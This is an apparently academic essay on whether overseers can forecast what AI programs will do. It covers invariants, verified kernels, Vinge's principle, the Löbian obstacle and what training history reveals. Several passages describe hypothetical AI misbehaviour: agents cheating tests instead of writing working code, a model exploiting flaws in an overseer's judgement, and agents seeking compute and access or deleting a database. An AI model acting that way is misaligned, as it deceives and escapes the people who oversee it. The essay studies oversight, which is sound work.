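Jones repeated the batch test on ordinary text generation, which shows how often a change in wording changes the final answer. Qwen2.5-7B answered 256 school-level maths problems by greedy decoding, once in batches of 16 and once in batches of 8. Changing the batch size changed 2.3 per cent of its final answers, compared with 21 per cent when the model used Soft Thinking, a continuous method. Figures for the continuous method can therefore be a poor guide to ordinary text.

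The effect was larger in three models built for long reasoning, which wrote ordinary tokens with random sampling. Regrouping changed between 10 and 22 per cent of their answers, but none of the 132 changed answers came from the 477 cases in which the model finished within its length limit in both runs.

This is the best evidence here that an outcome can be stable when the path to it is not, though it has limits. A maths problem has one right answer, so different lines of reasoning tend to reach the same result, and the problems a model finishes quickly are probably the easier ones. With a longer limit of 4,096 reasoning steps, one of the three models still changed 17 per cent of its sampled answers on 128 problems. An early difference in wording could matter more for an agent choosing how to organise a project, because that choice has no single right answer.

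### Where runs end up

Some runs end in a state that is easy to recognise beforehand, such as repeating the same phrase over and over. Farid studied these loops in two families of small, older models, GPT-2 and Pythia. With each repetition, the score of the repeated token rises further above that of the next-highest-scoring token. At a low temperature T, the chance of leaving the loop at a given step is roughly proportional to e^(−Δ/T), where Δ is the gap between the two scores, so a loop becomes harder to leave the longer it lasts.

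In most of the loops, the gap levelled off after a few repetitions. Escape is then certain in an endless run, but it may take longer than anyone would let the program run. A typical loop in GPT-2 had a 50% chance of lasting one more cycle at a temperature of 0.67, and the same chance of lasting 1,024 more at 0.40. An overseer could use such figures to forecast that a long run at a low temperature will get stuck, without knowing which phrase it will repeat.

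A model can remain repetitive even after an exact loop is broken. Starting from a temperature of 0.3, Farid raised the temperature whenever a loop appeared. This cut the share of runs in loops from 68 to 6 per cent, but 94 per cent of the texts were still repetitive because the earlier copies remained in the text and kept influencing what came next. At a temperature of 0.2, Qwen3-0.6B, a small reasoning model, kept returning to the same step in slightly different words and reached its length limit on 13 of 18 maths problems.

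Repeated rewriting can also become predictable. In 2025 Wang and colleagues had language models paraphrase a text, then paraphrase the paraphrase, and so on. According to Farid's summary of their results, the texts ended up alternating between two versions, even with random sampling. This is real text generation, but each paraphrase is based only on the latest version, whereas a reply in a conversation can also draw on earlier turns.

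In *Geometric Dynamics of Agentic Loops in Large Language Models*, Tacheny (2025) compared telling a model to paraphrase its text at each step with telling it to negate the text. He converted every version into a point representing its meaning and measured how close successive points were. Under paraphrasing the points gathered in a stable cluster, which he calls *contractive* behaviour. Under negation the same model produced no lasting cluster, which he calls *exploratory*. Because the result depended on the instruction, an overseer can't say whether a model's output will settle down without knowing the instruction it is given.

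Both labels describe meaning as Tacheny measures it, so a contractive loop may keep changing its wording indefinitely. His definition of exploratory behaviour includes unbounded movement, but his points all lie on the surface of a sphere, so they can keep moving without ever being more than a fixed distance apart. If no cluster appears in a finite run, one might still form later, as happened in some of Jones's long runs.

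The best-known recurring end state appeared when two copies of Claude talked to each other with no set task. Anthropic described these conversations in the May 2025 system card for its Claude 4 models, a report on the models' abilities and risks. The copies soon turned to consciousness and the nature of their own existence in 90 to 100 per cent of the conversations. By 30 turns most had moved on to gratitude and spiritual themes, and some ended in emoji or near silence. Anthropic called this a "spiritual bliss" attractor and said it had not intentionally trained the models to do this.

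Jones's later experiments are similar but are not independent evidence that language models drift towards philosophy when left alone. His main prompt tells the model that it is an AI talking with another AI and has complete freedom, and some of his loops repeat "The existence" or "The question" in paragraph after paragraph. But he was steering the network with numbers derived from sentences about consciousness, and he found that the direction of steering determines the text of the loop.

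The conversations between copies of Claude were real text with a growing context, and the same theme recurred even though random sampling changed the wording each time. An overseer could have predicted the topic with some confidence, but hardly any of the sentences. The prediction would have been much less certain for a model with a specific task or role. In Anthropic's automated tests of such models, the same state appeared within 50 turns in about 13 per cent of conversations.

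## Can the overseer foresee the outcome without foreseeing the steps?

The forecast that two copies of Claude would end up talking about consciousness came from watching earlier conversations. But an overseer can sometimes predict where a run will lead without having seen one like it. One way is to prove that every possible run shares some feature. Another is to know what the program is trying to achieve and how good it is at reaching goals of that kind.

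### Invariants

Suppose a program starts a running total at 0 and adds or subtracts 2 at each step. It may choose between them by tossing a coin, reading the weather report or asking a language model. The total is even after any number of steps, whichever method the program uses.

The proof uses *induction* over steps. The total is even at the start. If it is even before a step, it equals 2k for some whole number k, and the step changes it to 2(k + 1) or 2(k − 1), which is also even. The total therefore stays even for as long as the program runs. A property that holds at the start and that every step preserves is called an *invariant*. The overseer can forecast that the total will be even without computing the run or knowing how the program selects each step, so the forecast holds even if the program is chaotic or some of its inputs are unknown.

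The overseer can also foresee that the total will be a multiple of 4 after a million steps, because half the total changes by 1 at each step and so is even after an even number of steps. But whether the total ever reaches 100 depends on the choices, so an overseer who knows nothing about them can't foresee whether it will.

The Collatz procedure has an invariant too. Tripling a number and adding one never gives a multiple of three, and halving never turns a non-multiple of three into a multiple. So after its first tripling step, a Collatz sequence never again contains a multiple of three, even if it climbs forever. Proving that every sequence reaches 1 takes a different kind of argument. The usual approach is to find a quantity that keeps shrinking but can't shrink forever, and nobody has found one for Collatz.

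Sometimes a property holds at every step but is too weak to prove by induction on its own. Let x start at 0 and y at 2, and at each step let the new x be x + y and the new y be the old x. Then x is always even, but knowing only that x is even doesn't prove that the next x will be, because y might be odd. The stronger claim that x and y are both even does carry over from each step to the next. Much of the work of proving things about real programs is finding stronger claims like this one. Rice's theorem rules out a method that succeeds for every program, but it doesn't rule out finding a proof for a particular program.

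### A kernel with a proof

The best-known large example is seL4, a *microkernel*. A microkernel is the small core of an operating system that decides which programs may use which devices and parts of memory. *seL4* describes the first version of the kernel's proof, which covered 8,700 lines of C code and showed that the code does what a separate mathematical specification lays down, and nothing else. The argument is again an induction. If certain invariants hold when the kernel starts to handle a request, they still hold when it finishes, so they hold after any number of requests.

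Later proofs added security properties such as *integrity*, which means that a program running on the kernel can't change data without permission. This matters to an overseer because, like the proof about the even total, it holds however the program chooses. An AI agent confined to one compartment may do things nobody foresaw, but it can't alter a file in another compartment unless someone gave it access. The theorem applies only if the people who set up the system kept the compartments apart.

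Every such proof depends on assumptions. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists the ones behind its proofs. These include the assumptions that about 340 lines of hand-written machine-level code (on ARM processors) and some 1,200 lines that start the kernel up are correct, that the hardware works as its makers describe, and that no device writes to memory without going through the processor. The proof that secrets don't leak doesn't cover timing, so a program might still reveal something by how long it takes. Originally the developers had to trust the compiler, which turns C into machine code, but they have now verified its output on some processors.

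The record since then fits this division. The seL4 project reports that nobody has found a functional error in the roughly 10,000 lines of verified code since the developers completed the proof in 2009. It has found small defects in every class of code that the proof assumes is correct. This is the project's own account, but outsiders found something similar in CompCert, a compiler with its own proof. They used about six years of processor time trying to make CompCert produce wrong code, and found no errors in its middle stages like those they had found in every other compiler they tested.

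The program that checks the proof could also be wrong. The seL4 developers think this is very unlikely and would worry about the other assumptions first. That is probably the right order, though proof checkers do sometimes have flaws, as Lean's kernel did in July 2026.

### Deep Blue and Vinge's principle

An overseer who is confident that a chess program will win usually has no proof that it will. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in a match in 1997, played far better than the people who programmed it. If they could have predicted its moves, they could have made those moves themselves and played as well as it did. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, concludes more generally that in any domain too complicated for perfect play, a less intelligent agent can't predict the exact moves of a more intelligent one.

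The principle is named after Vernor Vinge, a novelist and mathematician who once tried to write about the first human with amplified intelligence. His editor replied, "you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else."

A reader of the Arbital entry objected that a person could predict every move Deep Blue makes by working through its program with pencil and paper. That is true, and the entry allows for it with the words "without machine aid". Deep Blue examined about 200 million positions a second, so someone who checked one position a second, without sleeping, would need more than 1,100 years to reproduce three minutes of its search. The principle is therefore a limit on unaided judgement. In a closed run, an overseer with enough computing power can overcome that limit by running a copy of the program.

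Even without a copy of Deep Blue, the programmers knew that it would try to win, because they had written the search that picked its moves. *Vingean reflection* calls this a "well-justified but abstract belief". Arbital calls the resulting state of mind *Vingean uncertainty*, in which someone becomes less sure of an agent's next action and surer of where its actions will lead.

A forecaster can be confident about how a game will end while being unsure of every move in it. Arbital explains this with an imaginary player called RandomBlue. In each position, the forecaster writes down a probability for each move that Deep Blue might make, and RandomBlue picks its move at random with those probabilities. The forecaster's prediction for any single move is the same for both players, but the predictions for the outcome of the game are very different.

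Suppose that 40 times in a game there are two plausible moves, one that keeps a winning position and one that loses it. The forecaster can't tell them apart, so gives each a probability of one half. A player who can tell them apart chooses correctly all 40 times and wins. RandomBlue, choosing by those probabilities, has a 1/2⁴⁰ chance of doing the same, or about one in a trillion. The forecaster is logically uncertain about which moves are good, and Deep Blue's choices depend on which moves are good.

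If Deep Blue makes a move that looked poor, its opponent should worry, because its search has probably found something the opponent missed, but the opponent can relax if RandomBlue makes the same move.

### What a forecast of the outcome needs

To foresee the outcome without foreseeing the steps, the overseer must know the agent's goal. The agent must also be competent enough to achieve it, in surroundings where competence determines the result, and any of these conditions can fail to hold.

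The last two are easier to check. Deep Blue would have had no advantage at roulette. Its makers could be sure that it would beat them, but they could hardly be sure that it would beat Kasparov, who won his first match against it 4–2 in 1996. Whether competence is enough to decide a result depends on how hard the task is and how strong the opponent is. The rules matter too, since no player, however intelligent, can force checkmate with only a king and a bishop against a king.

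Knowing the goal is harder with a trained system. In *Taming the Fire of Intelligence*, Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum consider three things people might mean by an AI system's goal. It could be a summary of what the system tends to do, in which case nobody can know it before predicting the behaviour. It could be something the system picked up in training, in which case its makers may be wrong about what it is. For example, a robot trained to find a red square in a labyrinth may instead have learned to seek red floors, and would paint the floor red if it had paint. Or it could be a goal that engineers wrote in directly. They grant that knowing such a goal would solve the problem of prediction, but point out that the systems most likely to reach human-level generality don't have one.

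Deep Blue belongs to the third kind and a language model to the second, so confidence about Deep Blue doesn't carry over to a language model. Developers can test what a model seems to be aiming at, and they may often be right. But whether a very capable model will do what we want depends entirely on its goal, and a mistake about the goal does more damage when the model is more capable. *Unpredictability and the Increasing Difficulty of AI Alignment for Increasingly Intelligent AI*, a forum essay, makes this point using an agent whose goal only approximately matches its makers' wishes. The harder the agent pursues its goal, the more likely it is to reach states where that goal conflicts with what its makers want.

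An overseer who knows a program's goal can still foresee only part of the outcome. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, describe a 2002 experiment in which a search program had to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a repeating signal. The program turned the tracks on the circuit board into a makeshift radio that picked up signals from nearby computers. An overseer could have correctly predicted that the search would end with an oscillating signal without foreseeing the radio. This hardly matters in chess, where any legal way for Deep Blue to win is acceptable, but an agent that works on a company's computers can reach its goal in ways that the company would care about very much.

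Conversely, an observer can predict something about an agent's methods without knowing its goal. Arbital gives the example of finding a huge alien machine with superconducting cables. We could guess that the cables carry power efficiently, whatever the power is for. An overseer could likewise expect a capable agent to look for computing time and access, since these help with most goals. The overseer can use such predictions to anticipate certain kinds of trouble, but not to rule them out.

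### Does superior intelligence defeat the overseer?

Some researchers draw a much bleaker conclusion from Vinge's principle. In *Unpredictability of AI*, Yampolskiy (2019) argues by contradiction that nobody can predict a superintelligence's decisions. If a person could predict them accurately, that person could make the same decisions and would be just as intelligent, but a superintelligence is by definition smarter than any person. He concludes that this unpredictability "will forever make 100% safe AI an impossibility".

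The contradiction arises only if the person can predict all the decisions. A beginner can often predict a grandmaster's move, for instance when only one move is legal. The proof also assumes that intelligence is the only resource for prediction, which leaves out an overseer who can run a copy of the program on a fast computer. Even if the proof succeeds and no overseer can predict a superintelligence's specific actions, we can't yet conclude anything about its safety. Yampolskiy accepts in the same paper that people can typically predict a system's overall behaviour without knowing the intermediate steps, as they do with physical processes whose atoms they can't follow.

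The missing premise is that someone who can't predict the actions can't predict any important feature of the run. Whether this is true depends on the runs the overseer can't rule out. If they all share a feature, the overseer can predict that feature without knowing which run will happen. If only some have it, the overseer can't be certain, but may still be able to estimate a probability. For example, all runs of the adding program end on an even total, and all runs of an agent in a properly closed compartment leave the other compartments' files unchanged. But Yampolskiy's step is sound when an agent has the password to a customer database and its goal is uncertain, because some of the runs the overseer can't rule out end with the database deleted and others don't.

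Greater intelligence makes the problem worse because a smarter program can have more runs that the overseer didn't think of. Yampolskiy quotes Arbital's term for this, *cognitive uncontainability*. An agent may know facts that the overseer doesn't, and may win by a method that the overseer wouldn't recognise even after glimpsing it. Ruling out every bad strategy that the overseer can imagine is therefore weak evidence of safety. An invariant doesn't depend on imagining those strategies. Arbital's example of a firm limit is that even an arbitrarily smart agent can't turn lead into gold with ordinary, non-radioactive reagents.

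Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum do not make Yampolskiy's leap. They agree that safety doesn't require predicting every output, and ask only whether an overseer can tell if the outcome will fall within some target set, such as the outcomes in which humanity survives. Their argument that this may be impossible starts from deliberation, the weighing of reasons for and against an action:

1. No intelligent system can predict the result of its own deliberation with certainty, because it has to go through the reasons to find out.
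2. If a reliable method existed for predicting whether a system will behave safely, the system could apply the method to itself and so learn the result in advance.
3. Therefore no such method exists.

Their conclusion applies only to predictions made with certainty. People often predict their own decisions with high probability (one of the pair is fairly sure of not having ice cream for dinner), so the argument doesn't rule out probabilistic forecasts. They also accept that an outside observer could in principle predict a decision from the state of someone's brain.

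The argument does not fully rule out certainty either. Its first premise covers only facts that depend on the deliberation, and an overseer may be able to arrange things so that the important facts don't. A prisoner whose cell is locked from outside can deliberate all night about whether to leave and still be certain of being there in the morning. The second premise assumes that a safety method must be simpler than the system it judges, which an overseer with a much larger computer need not accept. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that a predictor as complex as the system might be just as dangerous. That is a fair worry about a copy with access to the outside world, but a weaker one about an isolated copy.

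For probabilistic forecasts, they rely on Roger Conant and Ross Ashby's 1970 *good regulator theorem*. As they read it, anything that controls a system must share that system's structure, so a controller would be as complex as the AI and need as much oversight. This reads too much into the theorem, which requires only that the best simple regulator's responses depend on the state of the system. Many states may share one response. A thermostat, for example, keeps a room at 20 degrees without a model of the air molecules.

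The forum essay on increasingly intelligent AI instead argues from the agent's model of the world. A more intelligent agent has a better model, and predicting its actions means predicting what it will conclude from that model. The essay then extends this to goals. In *reinforcement learning*, where an agent learns from rewards, the *value* of a situation is the total reward the agent expects to collect from there on. This expectation depends on the agent's model, so a less intelligent overseer can't predict it exactly either. But an overseer can know the agent's goal without knowing these values, just as people know that Deep Blue's goal is checkmate even though few can say how much value it assigns to a chess position. The overseer needs to know the reward, which doesn't become more complicated when the model improves. The essay also allows that good approximations of the value may be possible.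 Its stronger point is that nobody can yet tell by inspecting a trained system what reward it has come to pursue.

### Programs that design their successors

An agent that writes another agent, or rewrites itself, faces the same problem as the overseer. Soares and Fallenstein, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), note that a parent agent can't check what its successor would do in every situation. If it could, it would already know all the successor's answers, and the successor wouldn't be smarter. The parent has to approve the design on general grounds instead. Soares and Fallenstein write that engineers might verify that a military drone obeys certain rules of engagement, but that verifying an artificial general that runs a whole war, and that will think of things its makers didn't, would be "a different problem altogether".

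The natural approach is to let the parent take an action only if it can prove, in some formal system T, that the action is safe, and to give the successor the same rule. The parent can then prove that the successor will do only what T proves to be safe. To conclude that the successor will be safe, the parent must also prove, in T, that whatever T proves to be safe really is safe.

A theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955 blocks this last step. For any statement P, T can prove "if T proves P, then P is true" only if it already proves P. So if T could prove that implication for every statement, it would prove every statement, including 0 = 1 and "deleting all the files is safe". Like the halting argument, the proof uses self-reference.

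1. Construct a sentence S that is equivalent in T to "if T proves S, then P".
2. If T proves S, then T also proves that it proves S, since checking a proof is a mechanical task. Putting this together with what S means, T proves P. T can follow this reasoning itself, so T proves "if T proves S, then T proves P".
3. By assumption, T proves "if T proves P, then P". Joined to the previous line, this gives "if T proves S, then P", which is S. So T proves S.
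4. T therefore proves that it proves S, and from this and S it proves P.

For self-improving agents, this problem is called the *Löbian obstacle*. A parent can avoid it by using a stronger system than its successor's, since a stronger system can prove that a weaker one is sound. But then each generation has to use a weaker system than the one before, so an agent that starts with 100 levels of such systems can approve a line of only 100 successors.

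In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)* (2013), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff set out the problem using agents that approve the construction of agents very like themselves, with similar goals, in a repeating pattern like tiles on a floor. They found technical ways to avoid the loss of strength, but considered the underlying puzzles only partly solved. In *Proof-producing reflection for HOL* (2015), Fallenstein and Kumar built a working version of "if this is provable, then it is true" in HOL4, a program for constructing and checking proofs. Their version needs an extra axiom, which asserts the existence of an infinite set so large that ordinary mathematics can't prove there is one. Trust of this kind is therefore possible in real software, if someone accepts the axiom without proof.

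Fallenstein and Soares reviewed the research in *Vingean Reflection* (2015). They thought real agents were unlikely ever to base their behaviour entirely on formal proofs (MIRI, *New report*, 2015), but defended proofs as the best available model of abstract reasoning about a smarter agent. The standard theory of rational choice didn't help, because it doesn't allow for an agent that can't work out what its successor will do.

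Later work used probabilities instead of proofs. In 2016 Scott Garrabrant and colleagues described a *logical inductor*, an idealised procedure that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and improves them as it computes. They proved that it comes to rely on its own later probabilities. Roughly, on the assumption that it will later give a statement a probability of at least 90 per cent, it gives that statement about 90 per cent or more now. Löb's theorem rules out this kind of reliance for a system of proofs. The 2016 result applies only to the inductor's beliefs, not to actions.

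In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) tried to cover actions. Their first result is about an agent that chooses its entire policy at once, meaning its response to every possible observation. They assume that the world rewards an agent only for its outward behaviour, not for how it thinks. Any policy in which the agent rewrites itself is then matched by an equally good one with the same outward behaviour and no rewriting, so the agent never strictly prefers to rewrite itself.

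Demski and colleagues acknowledge that this hardly involves trust, because an agent that has settled every response in advance has no later decisions to be unsure about. Their second result lets the agent decide one situation at a time, which creates a new problem. Suppose an agent presses a red or green button twice, and its memory of the first press is erased before the second. It gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for red both times and nothing for one of each. If it expects its other self to press red, it presses red too, even though it would gain by rewriting itself to press green. They therefore assume that such cases don't occur. They call the resulting self-trust a "bold and unjustifiable assumption" on the agent's part, and describe all their theorems as sketches.

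None of this work yet gives developers a test they can apply to a real system that writes its own successor. Even if it did, it would answer only part of the overseer's question, because an agent that keeps its properties through every rewrite will keep the bad ones as well as the good ones.

### Saying exactly what would be acceptable

"The total is even" has an exact meaning, so a proof can establish it. An overseer would like a proof that the consequences of running a program will be acceptable, but nobody can yet state that claim exactly. This problem, the *specification gap*, also exists in ordinary software. The developers of seL4 warn that formal proofs establish "exactly what you have stated, not necessarily what you mean".

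Suppose a company wants a guarantee that an agent won't damage its customer records. It might start by requiring that the agent delete no record without an employee's approval. The agent could obey this rule and still overwrite every field with blanks. If the company extends the rule to changes, the agent could still send copies to a competitor, or talk a tired employee into approving something foolish. Each added rule is precise and closes one gap, but the company can tell what it means by damage only by recognising cases, and it hasn't seen them all yet.

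David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues nevertheless argue in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) that AI systems should come with mathematical guarantees. Their approach has three components: a mathematical model of the world, a specification of which effects on that world are acceptable, and a verifier that proves that the AI system meets the specification in the model, or at least bounds the probability that it does. Andrew Dickson replied the same year, in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, that such proofs are about models, and that nobody can model a human body or a society, or measure its present state, precisely enough for a proof about the model to guarantee much about the world.

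Verification has since become much less difficult. The original seL4 proof took about 20 person-years and 200,000 lines. In *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025), Sergiu Bursuc and colleagues gave language models thousands of exact specifications and asked them to write programs and prove that the programs met the specifications. The models succeeded on 82 per cent of the tasks in Dafny, a language designed for verification, and 27 per cent in Lean. The 17-million-line Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026 suggests that proof length is no longer much of an obstacle either. In December 2025, the computer scientist Martin Kleppmann predicted that AI would bring formal verification into the mainstream and that the difficulty would move to writing the specification.

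Dickson's objection is about the other two components, and making proofs easier to produce doesn't answer it. Easier proofs also don't change Pérez-Acle's 2026 result that any checker which never passes an unsafe program must refuse some harmless ones. That limitation seems bearable, because developers can often rewrite a harmless program until it passes. Dickson's objection seems harder to get around, because developers can't change the world to fit a model.

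Bengio and colleagues proposed a less strict safeguard in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). A separate AI system, with no goals of its own, would estimate the probability that an agent's next action causes harm, and would block the action if the probability was too high. This needs no proof, and the word "harm" can stay somewhat vague. But the guarantee is only as good as the estimates, and someone still has to check that the system's concept of harm matches people's.

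Exact specifications are most useful for limits on what an agent can do. If a bank refuses any payment that would take an agent's spending above $100 in a day, the overseer can be sure that the agent will spend no more than $3,000 in 30 days, however clever it is and whatever its goals are. But the overseer can't tell from this limit what the agent will buy. To forecast that, the overseer needs to know the agent's goals, which aren't written anywhere in a trained system's code.

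## What does knowing how a program was made add to knowing its code?

An overseer who can't find an agent's goals in its code can look instead at how the developers trained it. It is puzzling that this should help, because in a closed run the code and the starting state determine everything the program will do. If a random number generator happened to produce an identical file, that file would behave the same way, even though nobody had designed or trained it.

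A program's causal history adds nothing to an overseer's forecast of a closed run if the overseer has unlimited computing, because the overseer can compute the run without it. If the program takes input, its history can help even this overseer. For example, knowing that developers built a program for tax offices gives a clue to who will send it messages, and that clue may not be in the code.

Knowing a program's history also helps with a closed run if the overseer has limited computing power. Suppose someone multiplies two 300-digit prime numbers. The product determines the two primes, but nobody has published a way to recover them from it on any existing computer. Anyone who watched the multiplication already knows the primes, even though they could not have computed them from the product. More often, history only gives a reason to expect one result over another, which reduces logical uncertainty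 without removing it.

How a program was made can also affect how far to trust what it prints. Suppose a one-line program prints "113,327 is prime". The claim is right if the program's author tried every possible divisor up to 336 and found none, but it deserves little trust if the author guessed, even though the code is the same. Paul Christiano discusses a related case in *Towards formalizing universality* (2019), where two computations give the same answers but one works them out and the other has them written in. Someone might reasonably trust only the first, even if the written-in answers happen to be correct.

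### From past success to future success

The simplest inference from a program's history is that if it has done well, it will go on doing well. The strength of that inference depends on where the program came from. Suppose a program forecast whether a share price would rise or fall on each of 20 days, and was right on 18. Either it has a real method, which is right nine times in ten, or it is no better than a coin toss. A financial analyst wrote it with an idea in mind, and before seeing the record the overseer put the chance that it had a real method at 1 per cent.

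Each correct forecast is 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 times as likely with the method as without it, and each mistake is 0.1/0.5 = 0.2 times as likely. Bayes' rule multiplies the starting odds by these factors:

(1/99) × 1.8¹⁸ × 0.2² ≈ 15.9.

Odds of 15.9 to 1 are a probability of about 94 per cent. If the developers instead generated a million programs at random and picked this one for its record, the overseer might start from a one-in-a-million chance that it contains a method for forecasting share prices, because random programs rarely do. The same calculation then gives about 0.16 per cent. Among a million coin-tossers, about 180 would get exactly 18 forecasts right by luck. The record is the same in both cases, so an overseer who hasn't worked out what the code does has to rely on knowing how many other programs the developers threw away.

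The overseer of a trained AI system can also ask what kind of thinking would have scored well in training. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, does this by drawing a graph of causes. Its example is a coding agent rewarded in training for the number of tests its code passes plus a score from another model. An internal pattern is likely to survive training if it led to high reward, and also if it was likely to arise in the first place.

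Very different motives can earn the same reward in training. An agent that wants its code to work and an agent that wants only to pass the tests will score equally as long as working code is the only way to pass, but they will behave differently once they can cheat. If training never offered a way to cheat, the overseer can't tell from the rewards alone which motive the agent has, and has to judge which one training was more likely to produce.

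How much the overseer needs to know about a model's training depends on *path dependence*, which *How likely is deceptive alignment?* describes as the tendency of different training runs to produce very different models. If path dependence is low, a general description of the data and training method may be enough. If it is high, two models that fit the same description may have different motives, so the overseer needs the record of the particular run.

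### From purpose to function

In 1971 the philosopher Daniel Dennett distinguished three ways to predict what a chess computer will do. From the *physical stance*, one works out the computer's next state from its present state and the laws of physics. From the *design stance*, one assumes it will do what its makers designed it to do. From the *intentional stance*, one treats it as a rational player that knows the rules and wants to win, and predicts that it will make a good move. The last two take far less work, but they fail if the computer is broken or badly designed.

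Dennett later gave the example of an alarm clock. Anyone can predict when it will ring without knowing whether a spring or a battery drives it, because they know what alarm clocks are for. What a clock is for is a fact about its history, because it depends on what somebody made it to do. The intentional stance doesn't strictly need this history, since one can guess a player's goal by watching it play. But knowing the history makes the guess more reliable, and it let Deep Blue's programmers be sure of its goal before it had played a game.

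In an AI system, a part's intended purpose is good evidence of what it does if engineers wrote and tested that part, such as the code that limits an agent's spending. It is much weaker evidence of what the numbers adjusted by training do. Developers may have wanted a helpful model, but their intentions affected those numbers only through the data and rewards they chose.

Knowing a program's purpose can matter even when it doesn't improve the forecast. In 1987 Dennett imagined a drinks machine that accepts American quarters. Its owners move it to Panama, where its unchanged mechanism accepts a local coin, the quarter-balboa, because it can't distinguish the coin from a quarter. Accepting a quarter-balboa would have been a mistake in the United States, but the owners chose the machine for Panama because it accepts them. An overseer who could predict every coin the machine will accept would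 still need to know its owners' purpose to judge whether it was faulty.

### From the origin of a part to its role

A program's history can also help explain its individual parts. In a 2019 comment on Christiano's post *Thoughts on reward engineering*, someone who was almost certainly the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger wrote that to understand what a model is doing, it is "definitely going to be necessary" to know how and why each component arose in training. A reply mentions "your mechanistic corrigibility post", and Hubinger posted *Towards a mechanistic understanding of corrigibility* (evhub, 2019) that August.

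He was answering a worry about training that relies on an overseer's approval. Suppose that a model, while working on an ordinary task, falls into a line of thought unrelated to the overseer. By chance, it leads to answers that trigger a flaw in the overseer's judgement and get a very high score, so training strengthens that line of thought. An overseer who searches the finished model for a plan to deceive will find nothing, because the model has no such plan. But the training record would show the habit growing stronger each time it earned a high score for poor work.

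Hubinger proposed saving every version of the model during training. If an attack on the overseer needs at least r training steps to develop, the overseer should check the new versions before r steps have passed, with the help of an earlier version that it still trusts. If it finds an attack forming, it goes back to just before that point and retrains. The overseer does not have to examine every version if oversight works up to some version and fails from then on. It can test the middle version, discard half the range and repeat, which takes about ten tests for 1,000 versions.

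The scheme needs training to change the model gradually. Hubinger thought this a reasonable assumption and said he would be fairly surprised if future methods didn't work that way. The other participant was less sure, and replied that a training method might predict where a series of small changes was heading and jump straight there. The scheme also depends on recognising an attack as it forms, and Hubinger called how to do that "still a very open question". Nobody knows the value of r for a real model.

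His word "necessary" is too strong in principle, because an overseer with enough computing power could do without the history. In practice, knowing how a part formed can help explain what it does. In 2022, Catherine Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic studied *induction heads*, parts of a language model that continue a repeated sequence by finding its earlier occurrence and copying what came next. The heads formed during a short period early in training, when the models also became much better at using earlier text to predict later text. This timing suggested that the heads were responsible for the improvement. The researchers then tested this more directly by switching the heads off in small models.

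### Christiano's four cases

Sometimes the overseer wants to know what a program has learned about the world. In *Towards formalizing universality*, Christiano asks when an overseer could know at least as much as a program, whatever beliefs we might reasonably attribute to the program. He calls this condition ascription universality and tests the idea on four kinds of program. Three of them try out many programs on old questions with known answers, keep one that predicts well, and use it on new questions. The overseer, an idealised group of people working together, can see the old questions and answers.

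The easiest case is a program that reasons by *deduction*. It starts from facts and a few general assumptions, such as the rules of poker and the claim that Bob's eyes are more likely to twitch when he is lying, and reaches an answer by short logical steps. The overseer can follow the same steps, see that the assumptions would explain the old answers, and conclude by Bayes' rule that the assumptions are probably true. The overseer can then draw the same conclusions from them as the program does.

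A program might instead *simulate a physical situation* and read the answer off the result. The overseer can again conclude that the model of physics is probably accurate, because the model predicted the old answers, but the overseer may have trouble interpreting the simulation. If the program simulates Alice and Bob in a room atom by atom, the positions of the atoms determine much of what Alice and Bob are doing. To work out what they are doing, the overseer needs a *bridging hypothesis* about which arrangements of atoms count as Alice speaking or Bob sitting down. It can search for one by checking which hypotheses also explain what it already knows about people. Christiano hopes that this search would not be much harder than the search that found the model of physics.

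The third program reasons in a way that works but no person would recognise. In Christiano's example, it forecasts whether the stock market will rise today by filling in a large table of numbers. Each row and each column stands for some yes-or-no fact, though nothing in the program identifies these facts. If the intended reading is right, the entry in row i and column j is the probability that facts i and j are both true. This constrains the table; for example, if fact i is certain, the probability of i and j together must equal the probability of j alone. Many tables satisfy all the constraints, and the program picks the one with the largest *determinant*, a single number calculated from all the entries. It then outputs the entry in the top left corner as its forecast.

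The overseer can easily learn from the record that the forecasts are good, but the record tests only one entry in the table. The other entries may contain accurate beliefs about companies, interest rates or elections, and the overseer doesn't know how to read them or whether to trust them. Christiano suggests looking for one hypothesis that explains both why the table obeys its constraints and why its forecasts succeed. The hypothesis that the entries are probabilities of particular facts might explain both, and so be simpler than two separate explanations. He calls this discussion speculative. He also doubts that people could find a clear argument for every good way of reasoning, so the overseer may have to trust a method because it has worked.

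In the last case, *one process designs another*. The new process may have no track record, but people often trust new code after light testing because they understand why it should work. Christiano's example is an automated mathematician that outputs only proofs that a proof checker has accepted. If the overseer knows everything the designer knows, it also knows the designer's reasons for expecting the design to work. It can use that knowledge to study the new process, and do the same if the new process designs a third. Christiano was tentatively optimistic about this case, although Löb's theorem prevents a similar chain of trust in a system that relies entirely on proofs. He was much more worried about opaque computations that "just work".

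His worry seems justified for today's AI. Training a language model is a search for numbers that predict text well, so the model's success at prediction is strong evidence that it has learned something, but only weak evidence of what it has learned.

### Two programs with the same record

Imagine a search that generates short programs at random and keeps every one that prints 0 at each of 1,000 test steps. It keeps these two:

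```
Program A:  at every step, print 0

Program B:  at steps 1 to 1,000,000, print 0
            after that, print 1
```

Programs A and B have the same causal history in every respect that bears on their behaviour. The same search produced them, the same test selected them, and nobody intended the change at step 1,000,001. An overseer who knows only this history must make the same forecast for both, and after a million steps the forecast will be wrong for one of them. Someone who reads the code can see the difference in seconds. The overseer might favour A because a random search is more likely to produce shorter programs, but it would have to look at the code to know which is shorter. If the history included every random draw, the overseer could tell the programs apart, but only by repeating the search to recover their code.

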